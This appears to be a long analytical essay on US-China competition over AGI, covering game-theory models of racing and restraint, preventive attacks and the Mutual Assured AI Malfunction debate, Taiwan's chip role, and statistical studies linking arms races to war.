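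Suppose the payoffs from AGI are those in the first table, where both countries race if they decide only once. In each round without AGI, each country earns 2.1 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 3. If AGI is ten rounds away on average, holding back is worth 25.9 in total and breaking the understanding is worth 25.2, so restraint can last. If AGI is only two rounds away on average, holding back is worth 9.1 and breaking the understanding is worth 10, so restraint breaks down.

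So a pact that works while AGI seems distant could fail once leaders believe it is close, even if the technology's risks and rewards haven't changed. A known end date would be even worse, because in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

The threat to retaliate also works only if each country notices when the other breaks the pact. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem for two competing companies, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. A company can develop a model in secret before releasing it, and a longer delay lets it build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is moderate, restraint fails if the delay is too long.

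Information makes races more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams choose once and cannot react to what they learn, so knowing that a rival is close can only frighten them. When rivals can react, information about what the other side is doing lets them enforce an agreement. Inspections might therefore make a race safer even if publishing test scores, which show how close a rival is, would make it more dangerous.

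### Holding back while the rival races

In the RAND model, a country gains nothing by holding back alone, because one accelerating country is enough to create the full danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a much bleaker argument from the same assumption. It describes a race already under way, in which one country deploys AGI and the other has to live with the result. The harm from a disaster falls equally on both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following.

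Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, that it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, that a disaster would do 100 in damage to each country, and that the follower gets none of the prize *V*. Leading is worth 0.8*V* − 20 − 10 and following is worth −20. Both include the expected damage of 20, so a country prefers to lead whenever *V* is above 12.5, but leading has a positive value only when *V* is above 37.5. Between these values, a country will deploy AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. The paper calls this range the suicide region. If a disaster did 1,000 in damage instead of 100, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 262.5, so the greater danger would not deter either country.

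The problem gets worse if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a country believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, following is worth −30, and leading is better for any prize above zero. Greater fear of disaster makes such a country more eager to lead. Sharing the prize would reduce the problem. If the follower received 40 percent of it, a country would deploy only when *V* was above 62.5, which is also the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile, so the suicide region would disappear.

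The cancellation is correct arithmetic, but it assumes that the rival will deploy just as soon, and no more safely, if the country waits. Some other models drop this assumption. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A state that pauses might still win, which would prevent the catastrophe.

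If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser kept 30 percent of what the winner got, the lower limit would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. An uneven race produces another outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning should pause even if a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, because racing would gain it so little. The laggard should race unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good.

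Roussel and colleagues use this to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's interest. But in their model, somebody still builds superintelligence when both states pause, so "pausing" is closer to extreme caution than to a halt. Nobody would win under a real moratorium, and a country that expected to win might find that harder to accept.

Fudenberg and Koh's model treats caution in the most detail. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster is possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. The leader can therefore remove the danger by slowing down, even if its rival doesn't, until the rival catches up. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, a company does better not to race all the time, even against a rival that never slows down, and matching the pace of safety research is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either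 outcome is possible.

In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and the middle range runs from a risk level of 0.5 to 1 on the model's scale. When safety research moves at 90 percent of top speed, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research thus makes AI safer and also makes restraint easier, because a company gives up less by waiting. But two companies that each expect the other to race can still get stuck in a race.

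Whether restraint by one side helps is partly a factual question. A leader that slows down gains time if its rival is months behind and relies on copying its models, but much less if the rival is equally advanced and works independently.

### Sharing technology with the laggard

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager examined a bargain in which the leader gives the laggard some of its technology and the laggard stops trying to build transformative AI. In each round of their model, a country can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery, an accident that hurts both countries, or both. Neither country knows how many discoveries transformative AI will require.

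Under the bargain, whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to come first. There are fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

The size of the gap often determines whether both countries accept the bargain. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. If the laggard is far behind, the leader has little reason to share in exchange for its restraint. In one example, the bargain works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. It fails at one because the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more because the leader stops sharing. In *The IAEA Solution*, the bargain requires a moderate gap only when the rewards of coming first are high. When ordinary advances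 in AI are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up.

Higher stakes can also make the bargain easier to reach, which is evidence against the idea that they always lead to racing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in their example from 4 to 1, the bargain no longer worked, whatever the gap between the leader and its rival. The leader had less to fear from a race and would not share its discoveries to prevent one.

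A deal in which the leader pays the laggard in money instead of technology can fail because the technological gap between them grows. Eventually the leader is so far ahead that it can stop paying without consequences. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal, which is a commitment problem. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries joined after the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is imperfect. Some scholars doubt that the treaty was really such a trade, and there is evidence that help with civilian nuclear technology made some countries more likely to pursue the bomb. The nuclear powers also already had their weapons, so countries that joined were not conceding a race still under way.

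An AI version would face further obstacles. China would have to accept coming second in a technology that some Americans say will decide who rules the world. The United States would have to share with China, but it currently restricts even sales of advanced chips there. A laggard that can already learn a lot by copying the leader's models also has less to gain from a promise to share them.

### What leaders believe

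Models can show which beliefs would make racing rational, but not whether any leader holds them. Nobody has measured the value of coming first or the harm from the shared danger, so modelers choose these numbers, and their choice determines the result. Readers who already favor or oppose racing can therefore find a model that supports their view.

The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president has to think about the next election as well as the national interest. Companies make many of the decisions about how fast to develop AI, and they may profit from a race that harms their country. Most of these models leave out attacks on a rival's AI program, which are covered by the bargaining model of war.

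Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that they may not. Suppose Washington believes the first payoff table above, in which the shared cost is 1, and Beijing believes the second, in which it is 5. Washington will accelerate no matter what Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but once it understands what Washington believes, its best reply is to accelerate too. A race can therefore start even if only one government believes in it. Rendall and colleagues write that so far only Washington appears to be spreading the idea of a race to superintelligence, so the case in which the two governments disagree may be more realistic.

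## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI program?

A country that expects to lose a race can also try to stop its rival from finishing. A preventive attack aims to keep a rival from growing stronger, before it poses an immediate threat. Against an AI program, it could range from a missile strike on data centers to an untraceable cyberattack. Data centers are already targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, though it wasn't trying to win a race to AGI.

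### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should almost always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995, James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of the answer is that they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which each has a reason to exaggerate. But governments that agree about the facts can still go to war because of a commitment problem, in which one state is rising and others can't rely on its promises.

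Robert Powell's 2006 work on war as a commitment problem explains why large, fast shifts in power are the most dangerous. A rising state can offer concessions to keep the peace, but it cannot concede more than it has now. If its rival expects to lose more than that later, no concession is large enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the canonical example of how this commitment problem can lead to conflict even between states with complete information.

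In an example with invented numbers, two states each hold half of a prize worth 1. A war now would be worth 0.3 to each, because fighting would destroy the other 0.4. One state is close to building superintelligence and, with probability *q*, will then take the whole prize. For the other state, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *q*), so attacking is the better choice once *q* exceeds 40 percent.

Both states would do better with a deal than with a war if the rising state kept 0.6, twice what it would get by fighting, and left its rival 0.4. But once the rising state has superintelligence, it can break the deal and take the remaining 0.4 as well. Its rival knows this, so it attacks while it still can.

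A nuclear war might be worth only 0.05 to each side. In that case, attacking is better than waiting only if *q*, the probability of falling behind, exceeds 90 percent. If falling behind only cuts a state's share from 0.5 to 0.3, attacking is never better, even if war would leave each side with 0.3, because waiting leaves the state with at least that much. The table gives the value of *q* above which attacking is better.

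| What the loser keeps | If war is worth 0.3 | If war is worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | Never |
| 0.2 | 67% | Never |
| 0.3 | Never | Never |

Binary stakes matter so much because, in the example, a leader who expects to keep nothing after a defeat might start a nuclear war, but has no reason to if they expect to keep even a tenth of the prize, however certain the defeat.

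Most attacks on an AI program would fall short of war, which makes them more tempting. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of quietly ending the rival's program, so that both states keep their halves, and an even chance of starting a nuclear war. Sabotage is then worth 0.275 on average, which is better than waiting if *q* is above 45 percent, compared with 90 percent for choosing nuclear war outright. A leader who would never choose nuclear war might therefore accept a 50 percent risk of one.

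### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, came to the same conclusion.

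Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in that report, and most of them have a counterpart in the example above:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including its size and speed
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

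A state is most likely to attack if its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last.

The leader is the likelier attacker, even though the country that is behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it would lose if a rival had it too. It may also have better weapons. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger rival over a machine that doesn't exist yet and might never do what the attacker fears. Likewise, it was Americans who discussed a preventive war during the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s.

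Katzke and Futerman are more worried. They argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence because it would bring decisive military power must expect rivals to see this too and treat the project as a threat to their survival. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they could win the race. But a project that large would probably be impossible to hide, and if rivals think they can win, the race is close and the leader might lose. A rival might also gamble that a limited attack could destroy enough data centers and chip factories to stop the project without provoking full nuclear retaliation.

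Patell and Guest observe that writers differ dramatically about the chance of a preventive conflict, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top of the range and Burdette near the bottom. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what governments believe. Katzke and Futerman reason about governments that are sure superintelligence would be decisive, while Burdette and Demelash ask what AGI would mean for governments that may be unsure. The low estimate could therefore become too low if leaders came to believe, like those who want to race, that superintelligence would be decisive.

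### Beliefs as the cause of attack

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller thinks that whether AI leads to war depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on how fast it is really approaching or what it will really do. For AI to lead to a war that would not otherwise have occurred, it must first give leaders a motive, such as fear or overconfidence. Deterrence must then fail, meaning that the leaders decide an attack is a good idea despite its risks. Both conditions depend on what leaders expect from AGI.

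Beliefs can also make an attack less likely. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and use it better. They would then want to spy on American laboratories and have no reason to damage them. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become may make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping quiet leaves them unprepared. Keeping quiet seems worse, because a government can discover the idea of superintelligence by itself and panic. Advisers who do explain can reduce the danger by being honest about the uncertainty, since a leader who hears that superintelligence might be decisive has much less reason to attack than one who hears that it will be.

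### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. Sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centers.

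The proposal is partly a prediction about how states will behave and partly advice about how they should. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no state could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, and that even the rival's allies would fear that the rival might lose control of it. They also think sabotage is feasible, because the largest data centers are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They conclude that states will consider sabotage, so they want states to agree on what would provoke it, respond in graduated steps, and inspect each other's data centers.

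Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a rival may not know which one should trigger a response. It may not even see the steps if the work is hidden or spread over many sites. A nuclear power can also be almost certain that its retaliation would devastate the attacker, but nobody knows whether sabotage would stop an AI program for long, since its owners could rebuild or move the work.

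Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge the proposal by the standards of mutual assured destruction. The proposal relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, rather than on retaliating after an attack. They argue that the saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike, and that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can later prove who carried it out.

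This answers part of the criticism, but a serious difference between sabotage and nuclear retaliation remains. A country with a secure second strike can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival's project succeeds and so may have to act on poor information.

#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research. They cite projections that it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to notice and respond, though a large breakthrough in algorithms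 could still take it by surprise.

Even slow recursive self-improvement could be hard to recognize from outside, because people may hand over the research to AI gradually. A spy would have to find out whether people in a laboratory still made the important decisions, which can't be determined by counting the chips in its data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same policy against the proposal, because a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might provoke a nuclear response. The example shows that vague threats can deter, but this threat deters sabotage, which the proposal depends on.

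#### Whether the threat would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises what may be the hardest objection. A state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Suppose a program costs 5 and superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state that builds it. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the program, continuing is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, which is better than giving up. Sabotage would need more than a 95 percent chance of success to deter the state. If the sabotage also did 10 in damage to other things the state valued, an 86 percent chance would be enough, but more damage also means more risk of war.

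Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its program, which would slow it down. It might choose a less dangerous way of developing AI if rivals reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion. If it ignored several warnings, its rivals would learn how aggressive it was. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race, which is less than the proposal's name implies.

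The threat also has to be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the argument he made with Rehman and Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Threats of smaller attacks are more believable, but those attacks would accomplish less. A threat to retaliate in kind might not deter smaller attacks, because a state that is losing the race loses less than the leader if both programs suffer. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

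#### Whether it would make war more likely

Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side is almost paranoid about the other and attacks because it misreads what the other is doing. Game models from RAND support part of this concern. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the option of preemptive strikes makes the race less stable, while shared dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

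Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that spies will watch foreign AI programs and military hackers will prepare to disrupt them with or without a formal doctrine. Agreeing on limits and warning steps beforehand could prevent some mistakes. But the proposal also asks states to avoid protecting their programs in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which makes attacks easier. States that accepted this would be making a bad bargain if the promised inspections never came.

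States could also use attacks to enforce a treaty. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. Its members would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Inspectors would still need to detect dangerous progress early enough for an attack to stop it. But a published rule that also binds its enforcers is easier to obey than a single rival's threat, because a state that complies knows the others are also holding back.

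### A long wait or a fast race

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, disagree about which part of a race is the most dangerous. Kreps fears a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how strong anybody else is. Her example is the early nuclear era. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other's intentions and limits, which contributed to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten the period before AGI. Kreps thinks that once AGI arrived, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so they would misunderstand each other less.

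Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, and that companies are already cutting corners on safety. In 2023, some held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were reporting outside tests that lasted only days or weeks. Governments would face similar pressure to let machines make military decisions, which could lead to what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. He also doubts that the habits that made the Cold War more stable would develop in time, because they took years of diplomacy and a lead in AI can change within weeks.

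Kreps and Brundage also expected different timelines in 2025. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Amodei's report that progress sped up drastically around the summer of 2026 fits Brundage's forecast much better. If Brundage is right, a long period of ambiguity may not be an option.

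Either of them could be right about the risk of war. A slow race with a 2 percent risk of war each year for 20 years would carry a total risk of about 33 percent. A fast race lasting three years would be slightly safer if the annual risk were 10 percent, for a total of about 27 percent, but more dangerous if it were 15 percent, for a total of about 39 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much speed would raise the annual risk.

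The commitment problem supports Brundage's view, because it is worst when power shifts quickly. Kreps's argument also depends on her assumption of moderate openness, in which governments can see roughly how much computing power their rivals have and how well their rivals' models perform. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage. A close race makes that worse, so going faster may destroy the openness her argument relies on. Her concern about ambiguity is still a good reason to want more openness at any speed.

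### Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. According to Brundage, American companies such as Nvidia design the chips and work with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. China makes some of its own chips and may eventually make a larger share of the world's supply.

A war over Taiwan that began for older reasons could lead to attacks on AI. Mueller expects that if China and the United States fought over the island, either might threaten or attack the other's AI sector to put pressure on it or weaken its economy and armed forces. AI could also become a reason for the war. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a permanent lead with Taiwanese chips, they would see cutting off the supply as a preventive attack that also served a goal they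 already had.

American export controls may add to China's temptation to attack Taiwan. The fewer Taiwanese-made chips Chinese AI companies can buy, the less they would lose from a war there. The controls also keep China further behind in AI, which makes a decisive American lead look more likely. The controls may still be worthwhile, because a weaker AI sector might leave China less able to fight, but their supporters should take this risk into account.

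An attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a superintelligence only months from completion, because American data centers would keep running on the chips they already had and the loss of new ones would take time to matter. An attack would be more effective against an American lead expected to grow over several years. It would also be one of the riskiest forms of preventive attack, since it could start a war with the United States and wreck the factories that China might hope to capture. A blockade would be less risky and could be reversed, so it is the more plausible choice for a leader who wanted to slow American AI without a full-scale war.

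The belief that chips will decide the future also raises Taiwan's value to Washington. Washington and Beijing might once have compromised over the island, but each could come to see losing it as unacceptable, which would make that dispute look all-or-nothing too.

### Restraint and resilience

Mueller writes that a state can try to avert a preventive attack by making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish it, or making peace more attractive. These measures can conflict. A state that hardens its data centers cannot also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed, and sharing technology may calm a rival but also helps it attack. Mueller thinks better ways of tracing attacks have almost no drawbacks, and that backup facilities threaten nobody, though they cost money and may slow progress.

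Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other's progress, keep up in AI development, and make its data centers, infrastructure and society harder to damage. Mazarr argues that the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it makes striking first a policy, while peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

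In the earlier example, sabotage with an even chance of success is worthwhile once the probability of losing everything exceeds 45 percent. If dispersed and better protected data centers cut the chance of success to 10 percent, that threshold rises to 81 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that a rival may interpret heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, and so become more certain that it will lose everything. A desperate state that can no longer use sabotage might also turn to something worse. Timing therefore matters, because protection built years before anyone is close to superintelligence should look less threatening than the same protection built in a hurry at the end.

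Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country total control. He also reports that, so far, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. If progress does become sudden, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

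RAND's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on such a forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

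Such defenses could reduce a state's temptation to attack by letting it keep more if it loses the race. In the example, a state that could keep even a tenth of the prize after falling behind would never have reason to start a nuclear war. The strategy requires no treaty or trust, which is a great advantage between the United States and China. But the countermeasures have to keep pace with the weapons, which might be impossible in an intelligence explosion. The strategy also helps the United States more than China, unless China prepares in the same way.

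#### Making a promise believable

Patell and Guest address the commitment problem by asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They call such a policy "restraint", which does not require the United States to stop developing AI or give up its lead.

Reassuring a rival is easier than it sounds because the rival must believe three things before it expects to lose everything: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States will use it to destroy its rivals. If it gives each of these an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined probability is 51 percent. That is above the 40 percent at which a war worth 0.3 becomes the better choice. Lowering only the last figure to 60 percent reduces the combined probability to 38 percent,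 just below the threshold, so modest reassurance could be enough. It also might not have to last forever, since the rival may expect to catch up later.

A promise of restraint faces two serious difficulties. First, it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A government can stake its reputation or a lot of money on keeping its word, but a state that dominates the world may no longer care about its reputation, and a sum that seems enormous today may look trivial after explosive economic growth. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had won. Second, intentions change. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president, they would have to wonder about the next one, and about how so much power would change anybody who held it.

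For these reasons, Patell and Guest propose measures that go beyond promises and would make conquest difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, and changing the rules on how the government may use its most powerful systems. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet. They accept that these measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

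Restraint would also have to cover private companies, or at least what foreign governments believe about them. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American laboratory that announces a plan to build superintelligence may therefore alarm the Chinese government even if the US government is not involved.

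## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Richardson's equations describe how rivals' arsenals grow, but not when a war will start. Since the 1970s, political scientists have looked for a link between arms races and war by checking whether the two sides in past disputes had been racing and whether the disputes became wars. In most of their samples, a dispute was two to three times as likely to become a war if both sides had been arming quickly. They still disagree about whether arming causes wars or is only a symptom of the hostility that causes them.

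Theory doesn't settle whether arms races make war more likely. The Roman maxim "If you want peace, prepare for war" implies that two well-armed rivals should avoid fighting because neither could win without heavy losses. The security dilemma implies that they are more likely to fight, because each side's weapons frighten the other.

### Wallace's index

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). This gap is unusually large for a study of war. The finding also mattered politically because the United States was then debating SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

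To decide which disputes followed an arms race, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending and calculated how fast it was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' growth rates, intending a high score to mean that both were arming fast. Two countries whose spending was growing at 10 percent a year would score 100, while a pair growing at 10 percent and 1 percent would score 10.

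However, multiplying the growth rates doesn't guarantee that. If one country's military spending grows at 50 percent and its rival's at 2 percent, the pair also scores 100, although only one of them is arming unusually fast. Wallace never made the measure public either, so other researchers could not check his scores.

The most serious criticism concerned the World Wars, which supplied most of the evidence. Wallace counted each pair of enemies as a separate case. If three allied countries fight three others, the data show nine wars, all of which support the theory if every country had been arming. But the nine cases are not independent, because countries often join a war to support an ally. Some pairs also entered the data when a World War was already under way. For example, when the Soviet Union and Japan went to war in 1945, both had been fighting other enemies for years, so their huge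 military budgets are poor evidence of a race between the two.

### Recounting the disputes

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, with a different index and different rules for counting cases. In one of his tables, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars (23 percent), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12 percent). (His abstract gives slightly different figures. It says that 25 percent of the disputes after a buildup became wars, and that almost 77 percent of the wars had no buildup before them, compared with 75 percent in the table.) Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between mutual buildups and escalation to war. He found the same after accounting for differences between the two centuries and for buildups by only one side.

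Diehl had good reason to reject Wallace's numbers, but he had too few cases to show that arms races make no difference. The rate of war was still almost twice as high after a buildup. With only 12 wars in the table, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, but the same percentages in a sample four times the size would have been statistically significant by the usual test.

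Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by pairing different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and significant in every combination. Leaving out the World War pairs made little difference, and not in the direction critics had expected. One test applied Diehl's own measure to 257 disputes, about three times as many as in Diehl's table. Of the disputes that involved an arms race, 26 percent escalated to war, compared with 8 percent of the others. If the disputes were independent of each other, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries.

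Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, show a similar result. A buildup counts only if it was mutual, began before the confrontation and was still going on when it started. A confrontation counts as a war only if fighting between the two sides killed at least 1,000 people. The measure of buildups is provisional.

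| Sample | Disputes after a mutual buildup that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

The problems with Wallace's index and counting are enough to explain why his ratio is the outlier. The other three ratios are close together, although the researchers drew different conclusions. In all three of those studies, at least 70 percent of disputes after a buildup did not become wars.

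The results also depend on how soon after a dispute a war must start to be counted. Sample found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had classified as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years. Arms races might therefore be more dangerous than the table suggests. But counting wars over a longer period also adds wars between countries that never raced, so the comparison is fair only if the period is the same for both groups.

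### Disputes that never happened

All of these percentages cover only disputes, which biases them against the Roman maxim. If an arms race deters two countries from ever getting into a dispute, the data leave out that success.

Suppose 100 pairs of countries have arms races and 100 pairs don't. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars. The other pairs have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. A dispute is then three times as likely to become a war after a race (30 percent against 10 percent). A researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that racing was dangerous, even though it had slightly reduced the number of wars.

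*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is the best evidence against the idea that arms races usually deter conflict.

By their count, only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 came after an arms race. Arms races therefore don't account for most wars, and a government that avoided every arms race would still face most of the usual causes of war.

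### Rivalry as a common cause

Countries race against enemies, whom they are more likely to fight anyway. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, complained that researchers had not worked out whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly, or merely appear alongside it. They wanted tests that included other possible causes, covered smaller countries and relied less on military spending. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, called their discussion generally well-reasoned and raised only a few concerns.

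An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem could be. Suppose bitter rivals have 200 disputes, 30 percent of which become wars, and mild rivals have 200 disputes, 5 percent of which become wars. Within each group, the rate is the same whether or not the two sides raced. Bitter rivals race before 120 of their disputes and mild rivals before 20. The combined data then contain 37 wars in 140 disputes after a race (26 percent) and 33 wars in the other 260 (13 percent). Racing seems to double the risk of war, although it has no effect in this example.

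Several researchers have tried to separate the effect of arms races from that of rivalry. Rider, Findley and Diehl studied rivalries from 1816 to 2000 and concluded in 2011 that war was more likely after an arms race if the rivals had already been through many disputes. Sample disagreed the following year, after comparing disputes between rivals with disputes between other countries under three definitions of rivalry. Mutual buildups substantially raised the risk of war in both groups, so rivalry could not be the whole explanation. Paul Senese and John Vasquez also found that the link between arms races and war remained after they accounted for alliances and rivalry.

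Even if studies measured rivalry perfectly, governments might still be arming because they expect a war. Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War?*, found that states do anticipate war, at least in conflicts over territory, but make their final preparations late, after relations have been getting worse for some time. So their earlier policies, including arms buildups, could still have helped cause the wars they later prepared for.

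Charles Glaser argues that if a state arms because an outside threat leaves it no better option, the threat is the real cause of what follows and the race has no consequences of its own. If it arms because domestic interests have distorted its policy, the race itself does harm. The distinction is sensible but hard to test, because a military budget looks the same whether the state was responding to a foreign threat or to a shipbuilding lobby.

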